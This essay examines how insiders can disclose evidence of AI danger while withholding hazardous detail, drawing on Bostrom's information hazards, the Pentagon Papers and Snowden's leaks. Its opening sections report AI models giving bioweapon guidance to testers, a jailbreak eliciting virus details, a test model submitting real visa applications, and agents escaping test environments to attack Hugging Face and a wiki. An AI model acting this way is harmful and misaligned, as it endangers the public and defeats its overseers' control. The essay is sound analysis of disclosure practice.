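# Disclosing evidence of AI danger without spreading hazardous information

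## Why can evidence of AI danger be dangerous to publish?

Disclosing evidence of AI danger means showing people outside an AI company that one of its models could do serious harm, or that the company has handled such a risk badly. Most of this evidence is in internal records such as test transcripts, incident logs and e-mails. Publishing it can warn the public and put pressure on the company, but it can sometimes also help someone who wants to cause that harm. Weapons scientists, biologists and journalists with leaked government files dealt with versions of this problem before today's AI companies existed.

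In the summer of 2025, David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, was testing a chatbot for an AI company that had hired him to look for dangers before its release. According to The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), the chatbot produced instructions for modifying a well-known pathogen to resist treatment, and then a plan for releasing it among the public. Relman told the newspaper about this but asked it to leave out the pathogen's name and other specifics because he feared inspiring an attack. He also declined to name the chatbot because he had a confidentiality agreement with its maker.

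A transcript of a model explaining how to carry out an attack is the best proof that the model can do this. If the output is accurate, the transcript also contains part of the instructions. More complete and accurate output makes the transcript stronger evidence, but also more dangerous to publish.

Leaving out hazardous details makes it harder for readers to judge the evidence. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google told The New York Times that the chats scientists had shared with it did not contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. Ordinary readers cannot check that claim, because they cannot see most of the passages that would settle it. They have to rely on experts such as the seven specialists in virology and biosecurity to whom the newspaper showed the transcripts. One called some of the proposed strategies realistic, and another thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists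 refine a plan. Other scientists doubted that an amateur could get far with any of it. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave the newspaper several of his own chats but judged others too dangerous to share.

An insider is a current or former employee or contractor with non-public knowledge of an AI company's systems or conduct. Relman, who held a transcript, qualifies. Other insiders have access to material that can be used more directly. A model's weights are the learned numbers that make it up, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model and alter it, for instance by training away its refusals. An elicitation method is the set of prompts, tools or further training that brings out a capability the model does not show by default. A common example is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past a chatbot's safety filters. The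 New York Times tried a standard jailbreak on ChatGPT, which then discussed details of a lethal virus. The newspaper reported the result but did not print the prompt.

### Four ways that true information can do harm

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading, or possibly spreading, true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Four of the types he catalogued matter most for evidence of AI danger.

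A data hazard is a risk from spreading specific data. Bostrom's examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. The weights of an AI model with strong biological skills would also count, as would the full text of a transcript like Relman's.

An idea hazard is dangerous even without such detail, because a suitably prepared person can work out the rest from the general idea. Bostrom adds that merely demonstrating that something is possible can make others more likely to try it and succeed, as with the nuclear bomb. In AI, an idea hazard could be a single sentence revealing which kind of cheap extra training removes refusals from a certain family of models. Redaction, which means removing or paraphrasing part of a document before others see it, works fairly well for data hazards but badly for idea hazards, because paraphrasing leaves the idea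 intact.

An attention hazard can arise even when all the information is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has to search through a huge number of possible methods, and pointing out the most potent ones shortens the search. A news story that named the pathogen on which chatbots give the best help would do this, even if every fact in it were already online. In response to Esvelt, Google's spokesperson told The New York Times that its experts had found the information in the Gemini chats to be publicly available and not harmful. If Bostrom is right, the fact that the information was public does not show that it was harmless, because a chatbot that picks out and ranks the options has done part of the search.

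Trying to hide an idea can also draw attention to it. An adversary who notices a clumsy attempt may infer that the idea is valuable. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. A conspicuous redaction in an AI company's safety report could have a similar effect.

The template hazard, the least intuitive of the four, comes from presenting a pattern that others can copy, such as a firm's way of organising its work or the behaviour of a bad role model. For example, a complete log of how one user coaxed a model through a long, forbidden project would show the order of the requests, the dead ends and the recoveries. Others could learn from the log how to do the same, even if no single step in it were secret.

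Bostrom did not try to weigh these harms against the benefits of openness, and he thought the best response to an information hazard is often to ignore it. He also warned that policies restricting information have often served special interests. An insider has reason to take that warning seriously, because a company that asks for silence usually has something to lose from disclosure.

### Hazardous, confidential and embarrassing

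The full typology is broad enough to include an intellectual property hazard (the risk that a rival firm obtains a company's secrets) and an embarrassment hazard (the risk of distress or lost reputation when awkward facts come out). So a company could call almost any internal document an information hazard without misusing the term. Companies and governments tend to prefer the word "sensitive", which is even vaguer.

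One way to classify the information is by who could use it and for what. Hazardous detail is the part of the evidence that would help someone cause harm, whereas a commercial secret would help a competitor, and an embarrassing fact would help critics, regulators and people considering a lawsuit.

One document can easily contain all of these. An internal test report on a new model, for example, might open with a description of the training method, which a rival would pay for. An appendix might give hazardous detail, namely the prompts that got past the model's refusals and the answers that followed. The report might end with an e-mail thread in which a manager asks the team to skip the retest to keep the launch date. A company lawyer might mark every page "confidential". Yet someone could cut the appendix and describe the training method in general terms, and the report would still show that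 the model failed its test and that a manager knew.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that, according to two people familiar with talks between AI companies and their outside evaluators, Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators publish, out of concern for trade secrets. Another person familiar with the talks said that the information evaluators need to judge a model's risk can overlap with what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property, which leads to arguments and redactions.

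*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) gives an example of why the overlap is hard to avoid. Companies report their models' scores on tests of good behaviour, but outsiders find it hard to tell whether training merely taught the models to game those tests. To find out, they would need details of the training, which are clearly commercial secrets. The public may have a strong interest in those details, and publishing them may carry little hazard. Some commercial secrets are also hazardous, since a technique that makes models much more capable is useful both to rivals and to people who intend harm.

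Embarrassment is the weakest of the three grounds for secrecy, but it has some merit. Bostrom cites a study that found evidence that publishing detailed transcripts of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee meetings stifled dissent. Employees of an AI company who expect newspapers to publish their messages may likewise put fewer warnings in writing, and written warnings are some of the best evidence an insider can have.

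Readers can't tell from a blank passage alone why it was redacted. Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 redacted one incident in full. The company had also asked one of its Claude models to review the draft, and it published that review. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the model ranked the missing incident among the most informative about the models' alignment (roughly, whether they pursue the goals their makers intend) and found that Anthropic could have published an abstracted version. If that is correct, the company could have withheld the hazardous or secret details and still published the part useful to the public. Independent reviewers occasionally see the redacted text. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, read the unredacted version of an earlier Anthropic report and assessed the scope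 of the redactions and the company's stated reasons for them.

### What the insider is trying to prove

How much hazardous detail an insider needs to disclose depends heavily on the claim they want to support. They may want to show that a model has a dangerous capability, that a company broke its own rules or took reckless risks, or that a particular incident happened. Public debate about leaks tends not to distinguish between these claims.

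Claims that a model has a dangerous capability are especially hard to prove safely. The natural proof is a demonstration, with a prompt, the model's answer and an expert's confirmation that the answer is correct. But the prompt may show readers how to elicit dangerous answers, and the answer may itself be a recipe for causing harm. A summary can leave out both, but it invites the objection that Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, raised about one of Esvelt's chats. She told The New York Times that plausible-sounding text is very far from what a person would need to act.

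Claims about conduct rest on different evidence, mostly about people: what the policy required, who knew that the company was not meeting it, and what they decided. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) drew on e-mails in which two employees told top executives that they feared the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. Months later, OpenAI's models escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations. Readers can understand and judge this account without seeing any code or prompts.

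Some accusations of recklessness seem to depend on what a model can do, such as the accusation that a company released a model it knew was dangerous. Even then, the insider doesn't need to prove that the model is dangerous. It may be enough to show that the company's own staff had concluded it was before the company released it. A dated memo can show this without including instructions for causing harm.

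An account of an incident can usually stop at what happened, when, to whom and with what result. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes an incident that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. A model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them. These facts are most of what the public needs to know, and they would not help anyone carry out an attack. Incidents also tend to leave traces with third parties. In this case, the State Department could check the account against its own records.

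METR investigated a more serious event. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had got past internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. Cotra, who worked on METR's report, says that it explained the methods but did not include METR's own prompts or code. The report was not fully open because of limited capacity and the need to protect intellectual property, not because of concern about hazards. Still, Cotra thinks a careful reader can interpret the findings about as well as their authors can.

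Evidence other than capability claims can also be dangerous to publish. An e-mail complaining that nobody monitors a certain system could help intruders until the company fixes the gap. An incident in which a model found a new way to break into widely used software may be hard to describe without revealing the method. These are mostly problems of timing and wording, whereas the details that make a capability claim persuasive are often the same ones that make it dangerous.

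The best-known statement by AI insiders, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), allows for this distinction. Signed by thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, it asks for protection for those who share confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. It accepts that such reports should avoid releasing confidential information "unnecessarily". Showing that a company missed a safety test requires disclosing much less than showing that a model can design a weapon.

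### Why the question matters now

Outsiders can probe a public chatbot, as Esvelt did, but not an unreleased model. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased system, Model 2, which The Next Web describes as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, one of the company's most advanced models at the time. Such models may also run with fewer protections. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports that the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning believe companies have in many cases not deployed safeguards on internal use. If so, an insider's transcript could be both more revealing and more hazardous than anything a journalist can get from a public product.

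US law largely leaves companies to decide whether to disclose evidence of AI danger. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no broad US requirement that developers tell the public about dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. A listed company must report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material to investors, and California requires large developers to publish how they assess certain catastrophic risks. But a company that sees something alarming in testing, with no data breach, investor impact or injured consumer, may have no clear duty to publish anything. In October 2026 the White House's new AI task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it assigned an official to design a process for reporting them to the government. Hoefer notes that the incident-handling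 practices federal agencies published that month are voluntary.

Nolan (2026) wrote *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* after OpenAI dismissed three researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety group. Nolan notes that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki site, and that the company reportedly knew for months but said nothing until independent researchers revealed it. They could reveal it because the agents had left traces on someone else's website. A test result from an unreleased model leaves no such traces, so the public can learn of it only if the company publishes it or an insider discloses it.

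## What did Daniel Ellsberg hold back from the Pentagon Papers?

In 1967 Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, ordered a secret history of American involvement in Vietnam. A Pentagon task force finished it two years later, in 47 volumes and about 7,000 pages. According to *The Pentagon Papers in the Federal Courts* (Kobrick, 2019), the Defense Department classified the study Top Secret and made only fifteen copies. Daniel Ellsberg, who had drafted part of it, read the whole study in 1969 as an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked closely with the Pentagon. He came to believe that successive administrations had deceived the public about the war, and that autumn he began photocopying the study. In June 1971 The New York Times started publishing excerpts, and the study became known as the Pentagon Papers.

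Ellsberg kept four volumes of the Pentagon Papers from the press and asked The Washington Post to leave certain numbers out of the rest. He held this material back even though he was accusing officials of misconduct and did not need to prove a technical danger.

### The volumes on peace talks

The four volumes trace attempts between 1964 and 1968 to open negotiations with North Vietnam. They cover thirteen major peace contacts, according to University of Texas Press, which later published them. One was a Polish-sponsored initiative code-named Marigold, and another was an attempt by the British and Soviet prime ministers in early 1967. Several governments and some private citizens had acted as go-betweens, and not all of the citizens had told their own governments.

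On 28 June 1971, just before he surrendered to arrest in Boston, Ellsberg told reporters that he had given the full study to the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in 1969, including the volumes on negotiations, which he said no newspaper had received. He later testified that he had made only one copy of those volumes and had given it to the committee, according to the transcript in Famous Trials' *United States v Daniel Ellsberg and Anthony Russo*. The National Security Archive maintains in *Brief for the United States (Secret Portion)* that neither Ellsberg nor anyone else ever released them. That is right about the newspapers in 1971, but it contradicts Ellsberg's statements that he gave the volumes to the Senate committee.

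Ellsberg withheld the volumes because of the negotiations then under way. At his trial in 1973, a prosecutor asked whether he had told a press conference in July 1971, in substance, that he held them back because he did not want to get in the way of US negotiations. Ellsberg replied that people often asked him about this and that he couldn't recall the particular occasion, but he did not deny having addressed the subject. According to the National Security Archive's slightly different account, he feared that publication would give the Nixon administration an excuse to halt the talks.

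The first worry is that the contents themselves could do damage, for instance by exposing a go-between who then withdraws. The second is that a government that wanted to stop negotiating could blame the leak, even if the contents were harmless.

### From the Senate to the newspapers

Ellsberg first wanted Congress to publish the study. A senator could call hearings, and the Constitution protects members of Congress from being questioned elsewhere about what they say on the floor. By December 1970 Senator J. William Fulbright, the committee chairman, had nearly everything Ellsberg had copied. In *Daniel Ellsberg's Efforts to Release the Pentagon Papers to Congress*, a chapter of his memoir *Secrets*, Ellsberg recounts that Fulbright's aide worried the entire Senate could lose access to classified material if the committee released the papers without the administration's approval. The committee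 had experience storing and handling secrets, so it was a fairly safe place for the negotiating volumes, but the risk of losing access gave it a strong reason not to publish anything.

Fulbright asked whether the study was only history, and whether Ellsberg could name one revelation that would attract wide attention. Ellsberg answered that no single page mattered very much. He said the study mattered because it showed officials, over many years, repeatedly escalating despite their private pessimism and misleading the public. He thought a reader might need a thousand pages, covering several periods, to feel the full effect.

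Ellsberg was trying to show that several presidents had behaved in the same way, and one memo, however well chosen, would not have been enough. He needed a long record, but a long record of policy debates doesn't have to contain much hazardous detail.

Other members of Congress were no more help. In early 1971 Senator George McGovern agreed to read the papers into the record, but withdrew a week later because he was running for president. Senator Charles Mathias wanted something on Nixon instead, and took about 500 pages of newer White House policy documents. Representative Pete McCloskey accepted several volumes but felt he first had to ask the administration for the study officially. When Ellsberg's wife, Patricia, asked why he trusted his own judgment over the senators', he said that he was the only one who had read the documents, an advantage he also had in deciding what to leave out.

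On 2 March 1971 Ellsberg told Neil Sheehan, a reporter at The New York Times, about the Pentagon Papers. Ten days later he let Sheehan read them in a Cambridge apartment and take notes, but not copy them. In *Daniel Ellsberg's Relations with Neil Sheehan*, a chapter of his memoir, Ellsberg explains that he imposed this restriction because he feared someone at the newspaper would alert the FBI, which might seize his other copies before the editors had committed to publishing. He did not impose it because the contents were hazardous. He wanted assurances that the Times would print something and give the story a great deal of space, and he hoped it would print the documents verbatim.

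Ellsberg knew that he could not enforce any of this. He told Sheehan that once he handed over a copy it would be "out of my hands", and that he would treat the handover as consent to whatever the newspaper did. He had already lost control before then. While the Ellsbergs were away one weekend, Sheehan used a key that Ellsberg had given him, removed the papers and had them copied at a shop. On 23 March, according to The Intercept (2023), Sheehan telephoned his bureau chief to say "I got it all". When Ellsberg finally agreed in April to give him a copy, Sheehan did not mention that a Times team was already working on the papers in a New York hotel. Ellsberg learned of the publication on 12 June, the day before the first article appeared, from another Times editor who did not know he was the source.

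The four negotiating volumes stayed out of the newspaper, however, apparently because Ellsberg's only copy of them was with the Senate committee. Keeping these most sensitive volumes outside the apartment worked as a safeguard, even though Sheehan copied the papers there against Ellsberg's request. If Ellsberg had stored all 47 volumes in the apartment and asked Sheehan to leave those four alone, keeping them secret would have depended on Sheehan.

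### The numbers on the cables

On 15 June a federal judge temporarily stopped the Times from publishing the papers. Ellsberg then approached Ben Bagdikian, an editor at The Washington Post whom he knew from RAND. He set three conditions, which he describes in *Going Underground*, the next part of the memoir. The Post would not reveal his identity, Bagdikian would carry a second set of the papers to Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska, and the newspaper would not print the date-time groups or message numbers of any cables it reproduced.

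A date-time group records when someone sent a message. An adversary who had intercepted the encrypted message could use its date-time group or message number to match it to the published text, which might help in breaking the code. Critics were already accusing the Times of having compromised American codes in this way. Ellsberg was sure that it hadn't. Weeks earlier, Sheehan had asked a former naval intelligence officer, who also said the cables posed no such risk. But Ellsberg doubted that the government would admit this in court, so he and Bagdikian spent much of a night in a motel room cutting out footnotes.

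This redaction was close to ideal because it removed the one feature of the cables that critics said was dangerous and still let readers see who had advised what. Historians lost an easy way to trace each cable to its original, but newspaper readers in 1971 lost almost nothing. If Ellsberg and the intelligence officer were right, the cut probably prevented little harm and was mainly an easy defence against the critics' accusation. Ellsberg set this condition after the Times had begun publishing, so it did not cover the first articles.

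The Post published its first story on 18 June and soon faced a court order too. Ellsberg, by then in hiding, wanted to send the remaining papers to several newspapers at once, before the authorities could stop him. A friend who had worked for a member of Congress persuaded him to approach one outlet at a time, which would keep the story in the news. In all, about twenty newspapers printed parts of the study, including the Boston Globe, the St. Louis Post-Dispatch, the Los Angeles Times and the eleven papers of the Knight chain. Courts ordered four newspapers to stop. On the night of 29 June Gravel read from his set at a hearing he had called himself, put the rest into the record and handed bundles of it to reporters.

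Ellsberg chose which newspaper got which part of the papers in order to hold public attention and to show the courts that an injunction was futile. He judged the hazard separately, first in 1969, when he made a single copy of the negotiating volumes, and again in the motel with Bagdikian.

### The harm the government alleged

The government's suits against the Times and the Post reached the Supreme Court within two weeks. Erwin Griswold, the Solicitor General, had to show why the justices should allow a prior restraint, an order that stops publication in advance. He filed a sealed brief listing eleven items, the first of which was the four negotiating volumes. Griswold argued that the volumes contained derogatory comments about particular people and might offend governments, and that publishing them was likely to close channels that could help end the war. According to the transcript in the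 Supreme Court's *New York Times Company v. United States* (1971), he said at the hearing that disclosing them would be of "extraordinary seriousness" to national security.

So the newspapers did not have the first item on the government's list. Griswold told the justices that the government had never known exactly which papers had leaked. The Times had supplied an inventory, but he said officials could not match it to their own set. The lower courts had therefore proceeded as if the whole study were compromised. Ellsberg's restraint may have protected the talks, but it did not help the newspapers in court, because the government could not verify it.

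Griswold had prepared the list in an afternoon by asking officials from the State and Defense Departments and the National Security Agency to tell him the worst items. The National Security Archive, which campaigns against excessive secrecy, later checked each one against the documents. The brief referred to CIA agents still active in Southeast Asia, but almost all the CIA officers named in the study were publicly known officials, such as the agency's directors. The one clandestine officer had left by 1971. A supposedly current military plan for Laos dated from 1961, and the government soon published it in full. Censors deleted one footnote about Soviet weapons from the official edition but left the identical note in another volume.

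Journalists noticed similar problems at the time, without the archive's benefit of hindsight. In *The Cynicism of Secrecy*, Bagdikian recalls a closed session at which a government lawyer produced pages he called among the most crucial of all secrets. The Post's Pentagon correspondent whispered that he had seen them somewhere before. Griswold himself conceded to the justices that there was "massive" over-classification, explaining that any compilation takes the classification of its most secret item. The Post's lawyers pointed out that this made even presidents' public speeches in the study Top Secret.

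Murray Gurfein, the first judge to hear the Times case, found no convincing reason, apart from embarrassment, why the documents would vitally affect security. Judge Gerhard Gesell, who heard the Post case, thought publication might interfere with delicate negotiations, more because foreign governments would see that Washington couldn't keep their communications secret than because of anything in the documents. If he was right, redaction could only partly prevent this harm, since any large leak would alarm foreign diplomats even if the leaker had removed every dangerous line.

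On 30 June the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the newspapers. The majority held that the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying a prior restraint, without finding that publication was harmless. Justice William Brennan would have required proof that publication would inevitably, directly and immediately cause something like the loss of a troopship at sea. When a justice asked the Times's lawyer, Alexander Bickel, to imagine a document whose publication would certainly cause a hundred young men to die, even he was unwilling to insist on publishing it. Chief Justice Warren Burger dissented, complaining that the case had moved so fast that no judge knew all the facts.

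Griswold told the court that, according to people he had spoken to, some promising diplomatic channels had already dried up. But in 1989 he wrote in The Washington Post that he had never seen any trace of a threat to national security from the publication. This is strong evidence because it comes from the official who had argued the opposite, but it applies only to what the newspapers published, and doesn't show that the negotiating volumes would have been equally harmless in June 1971.

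### What became of the missing volumes

Parts of the four volumes leaked to the press in 1972, during the war. The government declassified most of the text in 1978, and the historian George Herring published an annotated edition in 1983. The complete Pentagon Papers came out in June 2011, according to press coverage listed in *Supreme Court Briefs and Opinions* (Prados, 2011).

The declassified text makes Griswold's warnings look exaggerated. In more than a thousand pages, the National Security Archive counted five references to Australia, two to South Korea and one to Thailand. The brief had listed these allies as likely to take offence, but none of the references was derogatory. The government had also said that the release of prisoners of war was at stake, but the Archive found only eight references to them. Books and news articles had already described many of the secret contacts. The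 leaks of 1972 did not prevent a peace agreement, which the parties signed in January 1973.

This evidence weakens the case for withholding the volumes, but it applies mostly to the first of Ellsberg's possible reasons. If he feared Nixon would use a leak as a pretext, the mildness of the contents hardly matters, and nobody can know what Nixon would have done with a leak in 1971. Withholding the volumes was a reasonable precaution for someone who wanted the war to end and could not know what was happening in the current talks, though later evidence suggests it was probably unnecessary.

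Ellsberg's decision to withhold the negotiating volumes is harder to reconcile with what he was saying in public. He recalls telling two Newsweek journalists on 16 June 1971 that every word of the study should come out "in some fashion", and that this could only benefit national security. By then he had been keeping these four volumes from the press for months. Perhaps he meant that the public should see them eventually, once the talks were over, or perhaps he was thinking only of the volumes he had released. In an interview with Klausner and Hohenstein (*Why I Did It!*, 1973), he accepted that some secrets could be justified, but said that no one person, not even the president, should be able to keep such information from citizens without review. Yet nobody had reviewed his own decision about the negotiating volumes, except in the limited sense that a Senate committee had them and could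 have overruled him by publishing them.

The omission did little damage to his main argument. Ellsberg believed that the papers would have their full impact only if readers could see the whole history, and the other 43 volumes still ran from the 1940s to 1968. But they covered diplomacy less completely than the war. None of the three book editions published in 1971 included the four volumes he withheld, so readers who wanted to know whether the Johnson administration had missed a chance for peace lacked the Pentagon's own account of the talks.

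## What did Edward Snowden gain and lose by letting journalists choose?

Ellsberg read the whole Pentagon study and decided himself which parts to keep from the press. Edward Snowden was a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications and breaks codes. He copied far more material in 2012 and 2013, and left most decisions about what to withhold to reporters. As a result, editors could question officials before publishing, and specialists found things in the files that he might not have picked out himself. But he also lost control of tens of thousands of secret documents, and some of the newsrooms that received them made mistakes.

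### From Snowden to the newsrooms

Snowden tried to contact Glenn Greenwald, a columnist at The Guardian, in December 2012 and the film-maker Laura Poitras a month later, according to the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016). In May 2013 he flew to Hong Kong. Greenwald's first story, on the NSA's collection of Americans' phone records, appeared on 5 June, and four days later Snowden named himself as the source. Barton Gellman, who covered the leak for The Washington Post, writes in an essay for The Century Foundation that he was one of four journalists who received archives of documents from Snowden, along with Greenwald, Poitras and Ewen MacAskill of The Guardian.

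Snowden avoided The New York Times because he did not trust it (WGBH, 2014). Poynter (2014) traces this distrust to 2004, when the newspaper's editors held back a story about warrantless eavesdropping after White House officials warned that publishing it could be catastrophic. So he seems to have chosen his recipients partly for their willingness to publish over official objections.

Snowden's main condition was that the journalists would decide what to publish. He gave up any say over which programmes they covered or which slides they showed, according to Vice's *Blame the Press, Not Snowden, for Redaction Blunders in NSA Documents*. When the comedian John Oliver asked him how many of the documents he had read, he said he had "evaluated" all of them and understood what he had turned over, the South China Morning Post reported. Reading 50,000 documents at one minute each would take more than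 800 hours, so he probably did not read most of them.

The journalists then set rules of their own. Greenwald would not publish the names of intelligence workers below the top ranks, and he asked broadcasters who used the files to do the same. Before running the most sensitive stories, editors told officials what they planned to report and listened to their objections. The editors sometimes refused to drop a story but agreed to remove a detail.

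The files soon spread beyond the four recipients. In August 2013 British police held Greenwald's partner, David Miranda, at Heathrow airport, and days later The Guardian revealed that it had destroyed hard drives containing copies of the files. According to *How NYTimes, Guardian and ProPublica collaborated on the NSA files*, The Guardian then announced a partnership with The New York Times, which the non-profit newsroom ProPublica also joined. The Guardian gave them more than 50,000 documents. Within three months of the first story, The New York Times, which Snowden had avoided, held a large collection of his files.

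### How many documents?

The best-known figure for how many documents Snowden took, 1.5 million, is an official estimate. The House Intelligence Committee's review treats it as established, but the committee's press release, *Intel Committee Releases Declassified Snowden Report* (2016), calls it an estimate. Gellman objects that senior intelligence officers could only guess. Michael Flynn, who led the Defense Intelligence Agency, said officials assumed that Snowden took everything he could reach. Keith Alexander, then the NSA's director, said the agency could count only what Snowden had touched and might have downloaded.

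The number of documents the journalists received is even less clear. We Are The Mighty's *John Oliver just exposed a very big lie surrounding Edward Snowden*, a weak source, puts it at about 200,000. The 50,000 that The Guardian passed on mostly concerned GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart. Gellman wrote in The Washington Post's *How 160,000 intercepted communications led to our latest NSA story* (2014) that he also had 160,000 intercepted communications. They included conversations of people who were not surveillance targets, so publishing them in full would have repeated the intrusion he was reporting. These figures may overlap, and it is unclear whether the document counts include intercepted messages.

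According to the committee, by August 2016 the press had published or referred to less than 0.1 per cent of the 1.5 million documents, or fewer than 1,500. Even if the journalists received only 50,000, they used at most about 3 per cent of them. This is good evidence that the journalists were selective, because the committee was hostile to Snowden and had no reason to flatter them.

### The encryption stories

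On 5 September 2013, The Guardian, The New York Times and ProPublica reported that the NSA and GCHQ could get around much of the encryption that protects online banking, medical records and e-mail. Ball, Borger and colleagues described in *The NSA's Secret Campaign to Crack, Undermine Internet Encryption* how the NSA built fast code-breaking computers, worked with companies to put secret entry points into their products, and weakened an international encryption standard that it had written.

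The reporters had to find much of this in the archive. Jeff Larson of ProPublica told OpenNews that his team had only hints at first, and that he and Julian Borger of The Guardian found the programme, code-named Bullrun, during two weeks of searching in London. The security expert Bruce Schneier also helped Guardian reporters understand the documents, according to Privacy SOS's *NSA documents suggest powerful intel agency is engaged in a civil war*. If Snowden had handed over a short selection, he might well have left this story out.

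Intelligence officials asked The New York Times and ProPublica not to publish, because foreign targets might switch to communication methods that were harder to read. A GCHQ document in the archive warned that revealing even the "fact of" the capability could alert adversaries and destroy it. Bostrom calls this kind of risk an idea hazard. If GCHQ was right, cutting names and methods from the story would not have helped much.

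In *Why We Published the Decryption Story*, ProPublica's editors accepted part of this argument, conceding that some would-be terrorists might now change their behaviour (Engelberg and Tofel, 2013). They published anyway, because millions of innocent people were trusting protections that did not work, and because citizens can't debate the limits of a power they don't know about. If the government secretly learned to read minds, they argued, it would have a superb weapon against terrorism, but the public would still need to know. They thought the Chicago Tribune had been wrong to hint in 1942 that the US had broken Japan's naval code, but they distinguished that case from their own because the code-breaking had involved only military messages.

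The mind-reading example is a good argument for revealing that a power exists, but it doesn't help decide how much to reveal about how the power works. The newsrooms removed some specific facts and published the rest. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence replied the next day that everyone already knew the NSA broke codes, and that the harm came from the details, which gave adversaries a "road map". This complaint was narrower than the original request for silence, and heavier redaction could have addressed it.

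The New York Times redacted a passage in a budget document, and security experts suspected that it named the encryption standards the NSA had compromised. The Intercept's *A Redaction Re-visited* (2016) gives two reasons for the editors' caution. Naming one or two compromised standards might mislead the public into thinking the others were safe, and terrorists might learn which ones to avoid. The Intercept restored the passage in January 2016, after researchers found a back door in equipment made by Juniper. The passage referred only to "the two leading encryption chips", without naming them.

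So for more than two years the redaction had hidden much less than the experts feared. Meanwhile, Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, had heard that many foreign buyers now distrusted all American encryption products, although he suspected the NSA had compromised only a minority. Withholding the names may have protected some intelligence, but customers could not tell which products were compromised, and honest manufacturers shared the blame.

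### The country the editors would not name

In March 2014 The Washington Post reported that the NSA could record every phone call in an entire country and store the recordings for a month. The Post did not name the country, at the government's request. Schneier (2014), in *MYSTIC*, thought the omission hardly mattered, since the interesting fact was that the capability existed.

On 19 May The Intercept, a news site that Greenwald had helped to found, went further and revealed in *Data Pirates of the Caribbean* that the NSA was recording calls in the Bahamas and one other country, and collecting call records in Mexico, Kenya and the Philippines. The Intercept withheld the other country's name and the cover name of a firm that gave the NSA access to the networks, because of "specific, credible concerns" that publishing them could increase violence.

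Four days later, WikiLeaks announced that the country was Afghanistan. In *WikiLeaks Statement on the Mass Recording of Afghan Telephone Calls*, Assange (2014) argued that the editors had denied a whole population the chance to seek a remedy, and that warning officials in advance gave them time to destroy evidence. He said officials had exaggerated the dangers of publication before, and had known since at least March that the story was out, so they had enough time to protect their people.

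Assange had a point that Afghans most needed the information. American readers could judge the programme without the country's name, as Schneier did, but Afghans could not know that the programme concerned them. Al Jazeera's *Afghanistan's journalists betrayed* (2014) warned that the recordings could implicate Afghan reporters whose work required them to speak to insurgents.

Publishing the name also seems to have had consequences. Common Dreams (2014) reported that the Afghan government condemned the recording as a violation of its sovereignty. In September 2015 James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, said that Afghanistan had shut the programme down the day after Greenwald wrote about it. He called the programme the most important source of warnings for Americans serving there, according to The Hill's *Spy chief*, which noted that officials had rarely described such a specific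 loss in public.

Emptywheel's *Transcribing James Clapper* points out that if Clapper meant this programme, the dates do not fit. Greenwald's outlet, The Intercept, had left out Afghanistan's name at the government's request. If the shutdown followed a publication by one day, the likelier cause was WikiLeaks' announcement. In that case Clapper's account supports the editors' decision to withhold the name and counts against WikiLeaks. It also shows that the editors' decision could achieve little on its own. WikiLeaks was not known to have Snowden's files, and Assange said that anyone could work out the name from careless redactions in documents already published. Cryptome, a website that collects secret documents, had identified the country on the day The Intercept's story appeared.

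### Redactions that failed

An Associated Press review found at least eight accidental disclosures in the first eight months of coverage. Satter (2014) reported in *Media sometimes try, fail to keep NSA's secrets* that the disclosures exposed the names of at least six intelligence workers. None appeared to be undercover, but the AP found several of their home addresses.

Most of the mistakes were mundane. The Canadian Broadcasting Corporation blurred its documents so lightly that viewers who paused the video could read three names. The Brazilian station Globo showed two more names for less than a second. The New York Times put black boxes over text in an electronic file, but readers could copy and paste the hidden words, which revealed an employee's name and a surveillance target. When Oliver raised this case, Snowden agreed that it was a serious error but said that people had to accept some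 mistakes in journalism if they wanted liberty, according to HuffPost UK's *John Oliver Grills Edward Snowden*. Oliver replied that Snowden had to take responsibility for such mistakes too, since he had handed over information that he knew could be harmful.

The Guardian's error was more troubling because consulting US officials did not prevent it. The newspaper published a slide that appeared to identify an intelligence target living abroad, after showing the document to officials who did not advise against publishing it. A software engineer then worked out who the man was and tried to reach him at his office. The reporters had not understood that the slide could identify him, and the officials may have missed it too.

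Even a competent redaction can leave clues. Paul Dietrich, a researcher who found most of the errors for the Associated Press, worked out how many communications the NSA had intercepted in Italy by measuring the height of a bar on a redacted graph in pixels. He supported the disclosures but thought the editors had often been sloppy, and he assumed that any capable foreign intelligence service had done the same.

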